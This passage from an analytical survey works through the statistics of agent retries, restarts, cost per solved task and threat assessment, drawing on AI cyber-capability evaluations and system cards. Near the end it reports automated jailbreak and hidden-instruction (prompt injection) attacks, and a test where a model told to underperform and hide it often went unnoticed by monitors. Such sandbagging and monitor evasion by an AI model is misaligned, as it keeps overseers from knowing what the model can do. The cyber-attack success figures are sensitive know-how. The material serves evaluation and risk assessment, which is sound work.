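The best method for a large budget is therefore the one with the highest value of $-\ln(1-p)/c$. If a single call costs $0.05 and succeeds 20% of the time, its value is 4.5 per dollar. An agent run that costs $0.50 and succeeds 80% of the time has a value of 3.2. With $2 to spend, the probability that all 40 calls fail is about 0.01%, compared with 0.16% for all four agent runs. This calculation applies to one problem with known probabilities. If a single call can never solve the problem, any agent with some chance of success is better.

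Dong and Shigida found that on one easy problem the agent's cost grew almost as the square of the number of calls, because each call included a longer history than the last. They conclude that even where agents are necessary, each run should stop at the length that gives the best value for money. This is the cutoff rule with a budget in dollars. They used only one agent framework and do not claim that the result extends to software engineering, where an agent has to explore the code.

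Whether restarts beat continuing can depend on what the score measures. In *LLM4LLM*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models write fast low-level programs for graphics chips. With the model GLM-5, revising one program over ten rounds gave a correct result on all 100 tasks, while writing ten independent programs gave a correct result on 87. But the independent programs were faster, with an average speed-up of 1.95 times compared with 1.34 for the revised ones.

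Their own system works in episodes. After each one, it discards the conversation and restarts with the task and a short record of what worked and what failed. With ten trials per task, these restarts raised GLM-5's speed-up from 2.18x to 2.54x and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 2.27x to 2.45x. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Why the results differ

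The experiments gave the word "restart" quite different meanings. They also differ in whether anyone actually ran the new attempts.

| Study | What the new attempt keeps | Its budget | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | nothing | what is left of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens | replayed |
| Jain and Vedam, cutoffs | nothing | what is left of 30 calls | replayed |
| Jain and Vedam, new conversation | all edits and a short summary | what is left of 60 calls | live |
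| Wang and colleagues | nothing, or optional edits | a full new budget | live restarts of recorded runs |
| Shen and colleagues | nothing | about 93 of 100 steps | calculated, then 240 live restarts |
| Liang and colleagues | no new attempt | none | replayed |
| McFadyen and colleagues | nothing | a share of a fixed token total | replayed |
| Dong and Shigida | nothing | what is left of $2 | live |
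| Zeng and colleagues | short notes | what is left of 10 or 15 trials | live |

Differences in the remaining budget probably explain most of the gap between the first row and the positive results. Shen and colleagues tested restarts after only seven steps on average, so the new attempt had nearly all of the original budget. In the replays by Srinivasan and colleagues, at caps where tokens were already scarce, a replacement attempt began with at least a fifth of the cap already used, and usually more.

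A restart also discards what the agent learned by exploring, and this loss acts like the set-up overhead in the restart formulas. It is close to zero for a Codeforces problem and large for an unfamiliar codebase. Keeping the agent's edits reduces the loss. The best evidence for this is the test by Wang and colleagues, which used the same alarms for both kinds of restart and changed only what the new attempt could see.

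The mix of tasks limits the gain from restarts in every study, because most tasks in these coding benchmarks are ones an agent either always solves or never solves. Effects will be much larger in a study that selects tasks with mixed outcomes, as Shen and colleagues did, than in one that uses every task. The choice of model determines which tasks have mixed outcomes and how long a successful run takes. Changing only the model turned Jain and Vedam's small gain into a large loss.

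Replaying recorded runs is a reasonable way to study clean restarts, since a clean restart is just another attempt at the task. Replay tends to overestimate the benefit of restarting when researchers use the same runs to choose a restart point and to measure its effect. Shen and colleagues predicted a 45% success rate for their live restarts and observed 39%, although that difference is within the margin of error. Replay cannot test a restart that keeps edits or notes, because none of the recorded attempts began with them.

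## What does a solved task cost when failed attempts are counted?

Restarting, continuing and giving up all cost money, and comparing them requires a cost per solved task that includes failed attempts. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful runs. The company gives figures for a leading model on two of its cyber challenges.

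| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost of a run | Average cost of a successful run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Someone who averaged only the successful runs would underestimate the cost 78-fold on the first challenge and 135-fold on the second. If a share $p$ of runs succeed, each success comes with $(1-p)/p$ failures on average, so

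$$\text{cost per success} = \text{cost of a success} + \frac{1-p}{p}\times\text{cost of a failure}.$$

On the cryptography challenge, about 58 attempts fail for each success, and these failures account for $221 of the $224 cost per success. Failed runs also tend to cost more than successful ones because they often continue to the limit instead of stopping early at the goal.

Researchers already use this ratio to benchmark numerical optimisers. They add up the work of all runs, including failed ones, and divide by the number of successes, as *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) describes.

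### The lowest point of the cost curve

The cost per success depends on the cutoff. Suppose an evaluator has $n$ runs on one task, stops each run as soon as it succeeds, and measures the runtime $T_i$ of run $i$ in dollars. For a cutoff $c$, the ratio is

$$\hat\ell(c) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min(T_i,c)}{\text{number of runs with } T_i \le c}.$$

As in the ten-run example, this estimates $\ell(c)$, the expected cost with restarts at $c$, so the best restart cutoff for that task is the value of $c$ where the curve is lowest. Runs that stop on their own before the cutoff should count at their actual cost, and spending after the first correct solution should be left out.

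AISI calculated the cost per success at a range of token budgets, and Irregular at a range of turn budgets, for sets of difficult challenges. In both cases it fell at first and then rose as the budget grew. A very small budget produces hardly any successes to spread the cost over, while much of the extra money in a very large budget goes to runs where the model has already made a fatal mistake or faces a problem it can't solve.

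Single runs were fairly cheap even at high limits. AISI's runs, with a limit of 50M tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs, with a limit of 1,000 turns, averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few hard challenges came close to $100.

The table suggests that the limit on the network challenge, also 1,000 turns, was well above the one that would have minimized the cost per success. Failed runs cost about $42 on average, and successful ones $7.15. If every success had cost exactly $7.15, stopping all runs at that amount would have reduced the cost per success from $965 to $172. The real saving depends on how much the cost of successful runs varied.

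A curve in dollars can have its lowest point at a different place from a curve in tokens, because the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes have different prices. Prices also change, so Irregular suggests reporting token counts as well as dollars. For example, a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year.

### When there are only one or two successes

Suppose an agent succeeds once in 60 runs on average and each run costs $4, so the true cost per success is $240. An evaluator who makes 60 runs has a 36% chance of seeing no success, which leaves the estimate undefined, a 37% chance of seeing one, which gives $240, and a 26% chance of seeing more, which gives at most $120. The estimate can't exceed the evaluator's total spending, so a small evaluation can't show that a success is very expensive.

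When successes are rare, almost every run fails at about the same cost, so most of the uncertainty in the cost per success comes from the success rate. Dividing the average cost of a run by each end of an interval for the success rate therefore gives a simple interval for the cost per success. One success in 24 runs would give Irregular's 4.16% success rate. If that was the result, the exact 95% interval for the rate is 0.1% to 21%, and the interval for the $965 cost per success is about $190 to $38,000.

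With more successes, a bootstrap also accounts for differences in cost between runs. The analyst draws $n$ of the recorded runs at random, with replacement, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. A resample with no successes counts as an infinite cost, so the upper end is usually finite only if the data contain at least four successes.

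If $n$ independent runs all fail, the success rate is probably below $3/n$ (the upper limit at 95% confidence), so the cost per success is probably more than a third of the money spent. After $10,000 of cheap failed runs, a success probably costs more than $3,300, while after $2 it might still cost less than a dollar. This is a good reason to follow Irregular's advice to report the spending on unsolved challenges.

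These intervals are all for the average cost, and any one success may cost far more or less. *COCO* (2016), a paper on how a benchmarking platform for optimisers measures performance, shows how to estimate that spread. The platform picks recorded runs at random until it picks a successful one, adds up their work, and repeats this hundreds of times or more. When successes are rare, about 1 in 20 of these totals is more than three times the average.

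### Two tasks, two averages

Most published cost figures combine several tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of attempts at one task and 5% of attempts at another, and every attempt costs $10. After 100 attempts at each, it has spent $2,000 and succeeded about 55 times, or about $36 per success. But solving the first task costs $20 on average and solving the second costs $200, so the average across the two tasks is $110.

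The $36 is low because 50 of the 55 successes are repeat solutions of the easy task. With equal numbers of attempts, the pooled ratio is an average of the costs $\ell_i$ of the individual tasks, weighted by their success rates $p_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{0.5\times\$20 + 0.05\times\$200}{0.55} = \$36.$$

A task that the agent can't solve has a weight of zero. If such a task is added to the example, the money spent on it raises the pooled ratio only to $55, but the average cost of solving a task becomes infinite. The same problem affects simulated restarts. A companion paper, also called *COCO* (2016), accepts drawing runs from different problem instances only if the instances can be treated as random repetitions of one problem.

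Pooling can also put the lowest point of the curve at the wrong cutoff. The two populations described earlier have identical pooled curves, which are lowest at 1M tokens, but stopping there in population B leaves every task that needs 20M unsolved.

The curves from AISI and Irregular pool several challenges, so their lowest points may not be the best restart cutoffs for any single challenge. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose an evaluation budget. In population B, that budget would have given a success rate of 30%, although the agent could solve 50%.

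### Putting a price on unsolved tasks

A benchmark nearly always contains some tasks that the agent never solves, and one infinite cost is enough to make the average infinite. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, deal with this by letting a human expert take over. For model $m$ and problem $p$, the cost-of-pass is

$$v(m,p) = \frac{C_m(p)}{R_m(p)},$$

where $C_m(p)$ is the expected cost of an attempt and $R_m(p)$ its chance of success. For each problem, they take either this cost or the expert's fee, whichever is lower, and only then average over problems. This order avoids the $36 mistake, and no problem can cost more than the expert would charge.

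The expert's fee can then account for most of the result. Erol and colleagues ran ten models eight times on each problem. For problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, they set the expert's fee at $20. GPT-4o mini's average cost was $14.67 per problem, although one attempt cost less than a tenth of a cent. Paying the expert for 22 of the 30 problems would produce the same average, so nearly all of it comes from problems the model didn't solve in eight runs. When they repeated the analysis with fees from India, at $4.55 per problem, GPT-4o mini's average fell to $3.34.

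Eight runs are few for judging whether a model can solve a problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight. The problem then counts as costing $20, even though repeated calls to GPT-4o mini would solve it for about a cent.

Taking the lower of the two costs also assumes that someone knows in advance which problems to give to the expert. In the two-task example, suppose an expert charges $100. The agent should do the easy task for $20 and the expert should do the hard one for $100, an average of $60. A user who can't tell the tasks apart has to try the agent first. The best policy is then to call the expert after four failed attempts, which costs an average of $72 per task.

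Finally, the measure assumes that recognising a correct answer costs nothing, which can make it very misleading on multiple-choice questions. When Erol and colleagues told a small model to answer graduate-level multiple-choice science questions at random, its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real attempt by any model. Enough random guesses will include a correct one, but nobody could identify it without the answer key. The researchers' suggested remedies include leaving random guessers out of the comparison, requiring several correct answers in a row, and charging for wrong answers.

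### Moving on after each failure

Someone with a long list of equally valuable tasks can respond to a failure by trying another task. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) calls this Reset-and-Discard. Each task on the list gets one attempt per round and leaves the list once it is solved. The alternative, solve-to-completion, is to keep trying one task until it is solved before starting the next.

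The argument uses renewal theory, the mathematics of processes that repeatedly start afresh. Let $K$ be the number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task, so that $P(K \le k) = \text{pass@}k$. Under solve-to-completion, the process starts afresh after each solved task with a new, independent $K$. In the long run, it solves one task per $\mathbb{E}[K]$ attempts.

If the share of tasks still unsolved after $k$ attempts falls as $k^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ below 1, the expected number of attempts needed to solve a task, $\mathbb{E}[K]$, is infinite. The number of solved tasks grows as the total number of attempts to the power $\alpha$. Meir and colleagues measured $\alpha = 0.34$ for a small Llama model on programming problems. At that value, doubling the number of attempts solves only 27% more tasks, because most attempts go to the hardest tasks.

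Now suppose the user moves on after at most $\tau$ attempts at a task. In a very large pool, the expected number of attempts per solved task is

$$\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{\tau-1}(1-\text{pass@}k)}{\text{pass@}\tau}.$$

This is the restart formula for $\ell(c)$, with attempts in place of tokens. It is valid for a pooled curve here because each restart draws a new task. The result is finite for every $\tau$, so the number of solved tasks grows in proportion to the budget. Meir and colleagues prove that $\tau = 1$ is best for any mix of difficulties, because a task is more likely to be hard if an attempt at it has just failed.

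In a large pool where half the tasks have a 50% success rate and half have 5%, a first attempt succeeds 27.5% of the time. A second attempt at a task that has failed once succeeds only 20.5% of the time. At $10 per attempt, moving to a new task after every failure costs $36 per solved task, while retrying each task until it is solved costs $110. Both averages from the two-task example are therefore correct, one for solving any tasks in the pool and the other for solving every task.

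The lower price lasts only while there are new tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the cost per solve is $36 in the first round, $49 in the second and $68 in the third. Solving all 1,000 costs an average of $110 per task, regardless of order.

Meir and colleagues tested the method on the recorded agent runs from *Large Language Monkeys*, which include 250 attempts at each of 266 software issues. They shuffled these results to simulate both policies.

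| Share of issues solved | Attempts, solve-to-completion | Attempts, Reset-and-Discard | Reduction in dollar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,340 | 95 | 37.8 times |
| 15% | 9,576 | 293 | 34.7 times |
| 25% | 16,165 | 922 | 18.1 times |

These savings are so large partly because the comparison is with a strategy few people would use, making hundreds of attempts at one issue before looking at the next. In the two-task example, a limit of three attempts per task already lowers the cost per solve from $110 to $45, and moving on after every failure saves only another $9. The advantage nearly disappears once the budget is large enough for the whole pool. A small Llama model solved 81% of primary-school mathematics problems with Reset-and-Discard and 34% with solve-to-completion when the budget allowed an average of one attempt per problem. With an average of three, it solved 99% and 98%, respectively.

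The proof assumes that attempts are independent and all cost the same. If failed attempts cost much more on some tasks than on others, the next attempt should go to the task with the highest chance of success per dollar.

None of this helps a developer who has to fix one particular bug and can't switch to an easier one. If the bug is equally likely to be of the easy or the hard type, the expected cost of fixing it is $110 at the start. After five failures, the bug is almost certainly hard, and the expected cost of continuing is $193, on top of the $50 already spent. The developer can still use clean restarts to benefit from random variation between attempts at the same bug.

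### When wrong answers pass

So far, every accepted answer has been correct. Suppose instead that an attempt at a task is correct with probability $p$, and that the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $e$. The user retries until an answer passes. If $r$ is the chance that the verifier rejects an attempt, then the chance that attempt $k$ is the first to pass and is correct is $r^{k-1}pa$. The chance that it is the first to pass and is wrong is $r^{k-1}(1-p)e$. The factor $r^{k-1}$ cancels, leaving

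$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)e}.$$

This formula does not include the number of attempts. Retries make it more likely that some answer will pass, but an answer that passes on the hundredth attempt is no more likely to be correct than one that passes on the first.

Across a set of tasks, answers accepted after more failed attempts are less likely to be correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, estimated the quantities in the formula for Llama 3.1 8B on short programming problems. They used each problem's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which answers were correct. About 58% of the problems were easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. The original tests accepted all correct answers and about a quarter of the wrong ones.

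With these numbers, 96% of accepted answers to easy problems are correct, but only 37% of accepted answers to hard problems are. Most easy problems pass on the first attempt, so later attempts go mainly to hard ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct therefore falls from 84% on the first attempt to 58% on the second and 42% on the third, and approaches 37% after that. With one attempt per problem, the user gets correct answers to 56% of the problems and wrong answers to 11%. With unlimited retries, the user gets correct answers to 72% and wrong answers to 28%.

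A weaker model may never match a stronger one, however many retries it gets. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models more often produced wrong answers that passed the tests. For several of them, even the answers that passed were less likely to be correct than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o.

The best number of retries depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a wrong answer does $h$ times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the share of accepted answers that are correct is above $h/(1+h)$, even if attempts are free. In the example, the user should make at most two attempts if $h=1$, one if $h=4$, and none if $h=8$. Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number directly from recorded answers and found that it was at most five for all four models they compared at $h=4$. They tested only short programming problems,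 and for some models the share of wrong answers rose much more slowly with the number of attempts.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a later paper on mathematical reasoning, found the same pattern when experts checked a sample of accepted answers. More of the answers were wrong on problems where the model had needed more attempts before one passed, and language models acting as judges underestimated the error rate. If one answer in 100 passes and the verifier accepts 0.5% of wrong answers, about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

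Wrongly accepted answers also limit Reset-and-Discard, because a task leaves the list once any answer passes. Meir and colleagues tested a small Llama model on multiple-choice questions from many subjects. With a perfect verifier, it solved 87% of them using five attempts per question on average. With a simulated verifier that accepted 25% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones, it reached 63% after three attempts per question and stayed there. They prove that moving on after each failure is still the best policy if the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

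Better checking can raise the share of correct answers where retries can't. On the hard programming problems, a second verifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise that share from 37% to 71%. Running the same tests again wouldn't help, because they would accept the same wrong answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this by modelling how far repeated verdicts agree when choosing how many answers to generate and how often to check them.

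The cost per solve should then include the cost of checking. Suppose each attempt at a hard problem costs $10, and a reviewer who never makes mistakes charges $50 to check each answer that passes the tests. A correct answer takes 7.7 attempts on average, which cost $77. An average of 2.7 of those answers pass the tests, and reviewing them costs $134, for a total of $211. Without the tests, the reviewer would have to check every answer, and the total would be $462.

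## What chance of success should a threat assessment use?

A threat assessment should use the probability that a malicious actor succeeds at least once within their whole budget. An actor with one target may need only a single success, however many attempts fail first, whereas a buyer cares about the average cost of a solved task.

The budget covers both the length of each attempt and the number of attempts. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2M tokens and might reach 30% with 50M, which could be enough to cross a risk threshold. But 50M tokens is also enough for 25 attempts of 2M each. If every target has the same 5% chance per attempt, the probability that at least one of the 25 succeeds is $1-0.95^{25}=72\%$. If the agent always beats the same 5% of targets and never the rest, its success rate after 25 attempts is still 5%.

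The right budget depends on the actor. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at very large budgets are useful for assessing well-resourced actors, while results at small budgets show how accessible a capability is to everyone else. An assessment that covers both kinds of actor needs the whole success curve.

### What ten failures rule out

Suppose an agent fails in all ten attempts at a target. The highest success rate still plausible at the 95% level is the one at which ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

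$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/10} = 26\%.$$

At that rate, an actor who also has ten independent attempts would succeed with probability $1-0.74^{10}=95\%$. The result is 95% because we chose $p$ so that ten attempts would all fail only 5% of the time. An evaluation with as many attempts as the actor therefore cannot rule out a 95% chance that the actor succeeds, even if every evaluation attempt fails.

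More generally, after $n$ failures and no successes, the upper bound for an actor with $B$ attempts is

$$1-0.05^{B/n}.$$

To show that an actor with ten attempts has at most a 10% chance of success, an evaluator needs 285 failures in a row. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 2,981.

These are upper bounds, and the actor's real chance may be far lower. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is assumed to be equally likely at the start, then after ten failures the chance of at least one success in the next ten attempts is 48%. That figure depends heavily on the starting assumption, which is hard to defend for a task that no model has ever completed.

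### One particular target or any target

Most published success rates are averages over many targets. Suppose the average is 10% per attempt. If every target has that rate, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.9^{10}=65\%$ in ten attempts and 99.997% in a hundred.

Now suppose the rates vary between targets according to a Beta(0.2, 1.8) distribution, which has the same average. Nearly half the targets then have a success rate below 1%, and about one in twenty has a rate above 50%. The formula given earlier for Beta-distributed rates puts the chance of success against a randomly chosen target at 34% after ten attempts and 57% after a hundred.

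| Attempts | All targets alike | Targets vary, actor keeps to one | Targets vary, actor tries a new one each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 34% | 65% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 57% | 99.997% |

The last column matches the simple formula because each new target is a fresh draw with an average 10% chance of success. The same benchmark score therefore implies very different risks depending on whether the attacker wants a particular victim. An attacker set on one organisation may never get in if that organisation is hard to breach, while one who will accept any victim can move on after each failure, as in the Reset-and-Discard policy, and will soon reach an easy target.

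OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench show how large the difference can be. This benchmark tests whether a model can figure out how a compiled program works without its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved about 96% within four. Instead, with three more attempts, it solved only 29% of the tasks it had missed the first time. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

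### Completions on AISI's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent tries to take over. Each range is a single task, so repeated runs on it estimate the success rate against one target and avoid the problem of averaging over different targets.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the number of full completions on two ranges, The Last Ones (the simulated company network from AISI's earlier tests) and Cooling Tower (a simulated industrial control system). AISI tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports the result for the earlier checkpoint. The table shows exact 95% intervals for the success rate per attempt.

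| Range | Model | Completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

Ten runs give only a rough idea of the success rate, but three completions are enough to show a substantial risk from repeated attempts. At the observed rate of 30%, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. Even at 7%, the bottom of the interval, the chance would be about half.

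The results on The Last Ones are weak evidence that the later checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, there would be a 37% chance of their nine successes in 20 runs splitting at least as unevenly as six to three. The results on Cooling Tower add to the evidence, because no model had completed that range before. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimates of what leading models can do. A threat assessment therefore has to specify which version it covers.

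AISI expects budgets above the 100M-token cap to improve performance further. Of the six longest of its shorter cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt with a 2.5M-token cap, and the sixth on every attempt after AISI removed that cap.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the harder network as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models beat it in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

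The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its success rate per attempt above 74%, so the number of retries hardly matters on this range. The main uncertainty is how well the test represents a real attack. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. On The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the agent started with access to an undefended network.

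### Attempts and budgets in system cards

Developers publish their safety tests in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of one test for different attacker budgets. Automated attackers try to get harmful help from the model over several turns of conversation, adjusting their approach to its replies. For a budget of $n$ attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it avoids unsafe help in all $n$. The relevant figure for a threat assessment is the attacker's chance of at least one success, which is 1 minus the model's success rate.

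Other results in the card are averages per attempt. In one test, attackers hide malicious instructions in content that the model reads. The model's average rate of resisting them rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks now succeed 0.21% of the time on average. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attacks on the same case succeeds could therefore be anywhere from 0.21% to 19%, depending on how much vulnerability varies between cases.

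OpenAI describes its capability tests as a lower bound, because longer runs, better prompts or more training could reveal more. Astra reached OpenAI's Critical cyber level, which OpenAI summarizes as finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The summary doesn't include a number of attempts or a budget, so it could fit both a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts and one that succeeds nearly every time.

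A failed test is also weak evidence of inability if the model refused to answer. OpenAI therefore gives a second score on some biology tests that counts refusals as successes. On one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% originally and 90% with refusals counted as successes. The higher figure is a cautious upper limit, since the model might have answered some of the refused questions wrongly. A long run of failures is evidence of inability only if the model was trying to succeed, and the adjustment doesn't cover deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests and hide it, monitors often failed to notice.

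Earlier evaluations varied in how many attempts they allowed. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 attempts in OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, 30 in Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 10 in the joint British and American government report on o1. None of them let the agent revise its prompt after a failure, which a real actor could do.

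### What $36 of computing added

Wei and colleagues measured how much an actor could improve an agent with a small budget and no outside help. They tested an openly available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 security challenges from a competition for high-school students. The agent's average success rate on a single attempt was 58%. With eight hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, they could raise performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline, for less than $36 in computing costs.

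Part of this gain comes from allowing more attempts, because the baseline is a single attempt and the best results count any success among several. If every challenge had a 58% chance of success per attempt, a second attempt would raise the success rate to 82%, a relative gain of 42%. The actual gain from a second attempt would be smaller because some challenges were harder than others.

More importantly, the model solved more challenges when it could revise its instructions after each failure than when it made the same number of independent attempts. A pass@k score from independent attempts can therefore understate what an actor could achieve with $k$ attempts.

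Improving the first attempt can also make later attempts less useful. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. Five passes through this data improved results on new challenges for every number of attempts tested. After ten passes, the model did better on first attempts at the challenges used for training, but its answers became less varied and it did worse when allowed many attempts. Measuring only first attempts would not reveal this loss.

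Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number and length of attempts until the success rate stops rising, and that they show it has stopped. Their experiment used one fairly weak model and beginner-level challenges, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current models, but the recommendation doesn't depend on it.

### When retries are free, costly or impossible

Retries are nearly free if the actor can work on a private copy of the target, such as a program on their own computer. The actor can restore the copy after every failure and restart cleanly, paying only for computing. At AISI's average of $10 for a run of up to 50M tokens, $1,000 would pay for about 100 runs.

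A live system may change after a failed attempt, for example by locking an account. Wei and colleagues call such an environment stateful and assume that the actor gets only one attempt. The chance of success on a single attempt is then the right measure, though the actor may have spent a large budget preparing elsewhere.

Many real cases probably fall between these two. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, leads to detection that ends the campaign with probability $d$, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that attempt $k$ is the first to succeed, with no detection before it, is $(1-s-d)^{k-1}s$. Adding these chances over an unlimited number of attempts gives

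$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-s-d)^{k-1}s = \frac{s}{s+d}.$$

For a budget of $B$ attempts, the chance of success is this limit multiplied by $1-(1-s-d)^B$. The table shows the results when each attempt has a 1% chance of success.

| Chance of detection per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 9% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
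| 49% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Without detection, an actor who keeps trying eventually succeeds at any possible target. With a 9% chance of detection per attempt, allowing unlimited attempts instead of 100 barely raises the chance of success. To keep that chance at or below 1% whatever the actor's budget, a defender needs the chance of detection per attempt, $d$, to be at least 99 times the chance of success per attempt, $s$.

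Averages can mislead here too. If half of all targets have $s=2\%$, the rest have $s=0$, and $d=1\%$, unlimited attempts succeed against 33% of targets, but putting the average $s$ of 1% into the formula gives 50%. The formula also assumes that detection ends the whole campaign. If detection only protects the current target, an actor with a 10% chance against each of 20 independent targets has an 88% chance of succeeding against at least one.

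Published evaluations provide much more evidence about $s$ than about $d$. AISI's ranges had no defenders who could end a run, although AISI plans to add active defences to future ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 52% on evasion challenges, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, and reached 100% on simulated network attacks. Irregular also found that Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The 52% can't be converted into a value for $d$, because an average over test challenges doesn't give the chance that a particular organisation would notice an attempt and stop the campaign.

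### Can the actor recognise a success?

One success among many attempts helps an actor only if the actor can tell which attempt succeeded. Wei and colleagues argue that this is usually easy in cybersecurity, because an intruder either gains access or doesn't. In that case, the actor has a reliable verifier, and the formulas above apply directly.

An actor who wants instructions for making something dangerous may have no reliable way to check whether an answer is correct. Suppose a model gives a correct answer 10% of the time and the actor collects ten independent answers. There is a 65% chance that at least one is correct, but if the actor can't tell them apart and picks one at random, the chance that it is correct is still 10%. Testing every answer could be slow, expensive or dangerous, and could lead to detection. For this actor, the threat assessment needs to account for how easily and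 accurately they can check answers, as well as the model's success rate.

### Estimating chances too small to observe

An evaluator will probably never see a success from an agent that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. Phuong and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proposed dividing such a task into milestones. The evaluator starts the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, measures how often it reaches the next one, and multiplies the success rates. For example, four milestones with a 10% success rate each give 1 in 10,000. A hundred runs at each milestone would produce about ten successes, enough for a rough estimate of the product.

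On one task, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the whole task in one run was below 1 in 2,700. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) found that what the same 40 failures imply about a campaign of many attempts depends mostly on how much progress a failure erases.

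Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures support, with 97.5% confidence, a chance of less than 1% that the agent completes the task within 169 attempts. A more exact computer-assisted proof raises that limit to 185. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the limit is only 10.

For example, suppose each of four milestones has a 1% chance of success per attempt. An agent that loses all progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, and its chance of getting them within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance rises to 1.8%.

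These results assume that the success rate at each milestone never rises above the rate measured from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a shared cause can break this assumption. Suppose one hidden factor, such as whether the target has a particular weakness, decides the outcome of every attempt in a campaign and is favourable in 10% of campaigns. An agent that keeps its progress then has a 10% chance of completing two milestones in two attempts, whereas multiplying their individual 10% success rates gives 1%. The calculation also leaves out agents that improve with practice and routes that skip a milestone.

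Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a critique by Højmark and colleagues (2024), which found that milestone estimates can be lower than the success rate on the complete task. One reason is that an agent may reach the goal by a route the milestones don't cover. If there are two separate routes, each with a 5% chance of success, an estimate based on milestones along one of them will leave out about half of the agent's successes. For a threat assessment, underestimating the chance of success is more dangerous than overestimating it.

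Phuong and colleagues let an expert help an agent with milestones it can't pass alone. At each step, the model proposes several actions and the expert chooses one that makes progress. The further down the list that action is, the more bits the help counts as, and each bit halves the estimated chance of success. Even choosing the first proposal counts as one bit, so adding ten trivial steps to a task would divide the estimate by at least 1,024 while hardly changing the task's real difficulty. The score may help to compare how much guidance two models need on the same task, but it is a poor estimate of probability.

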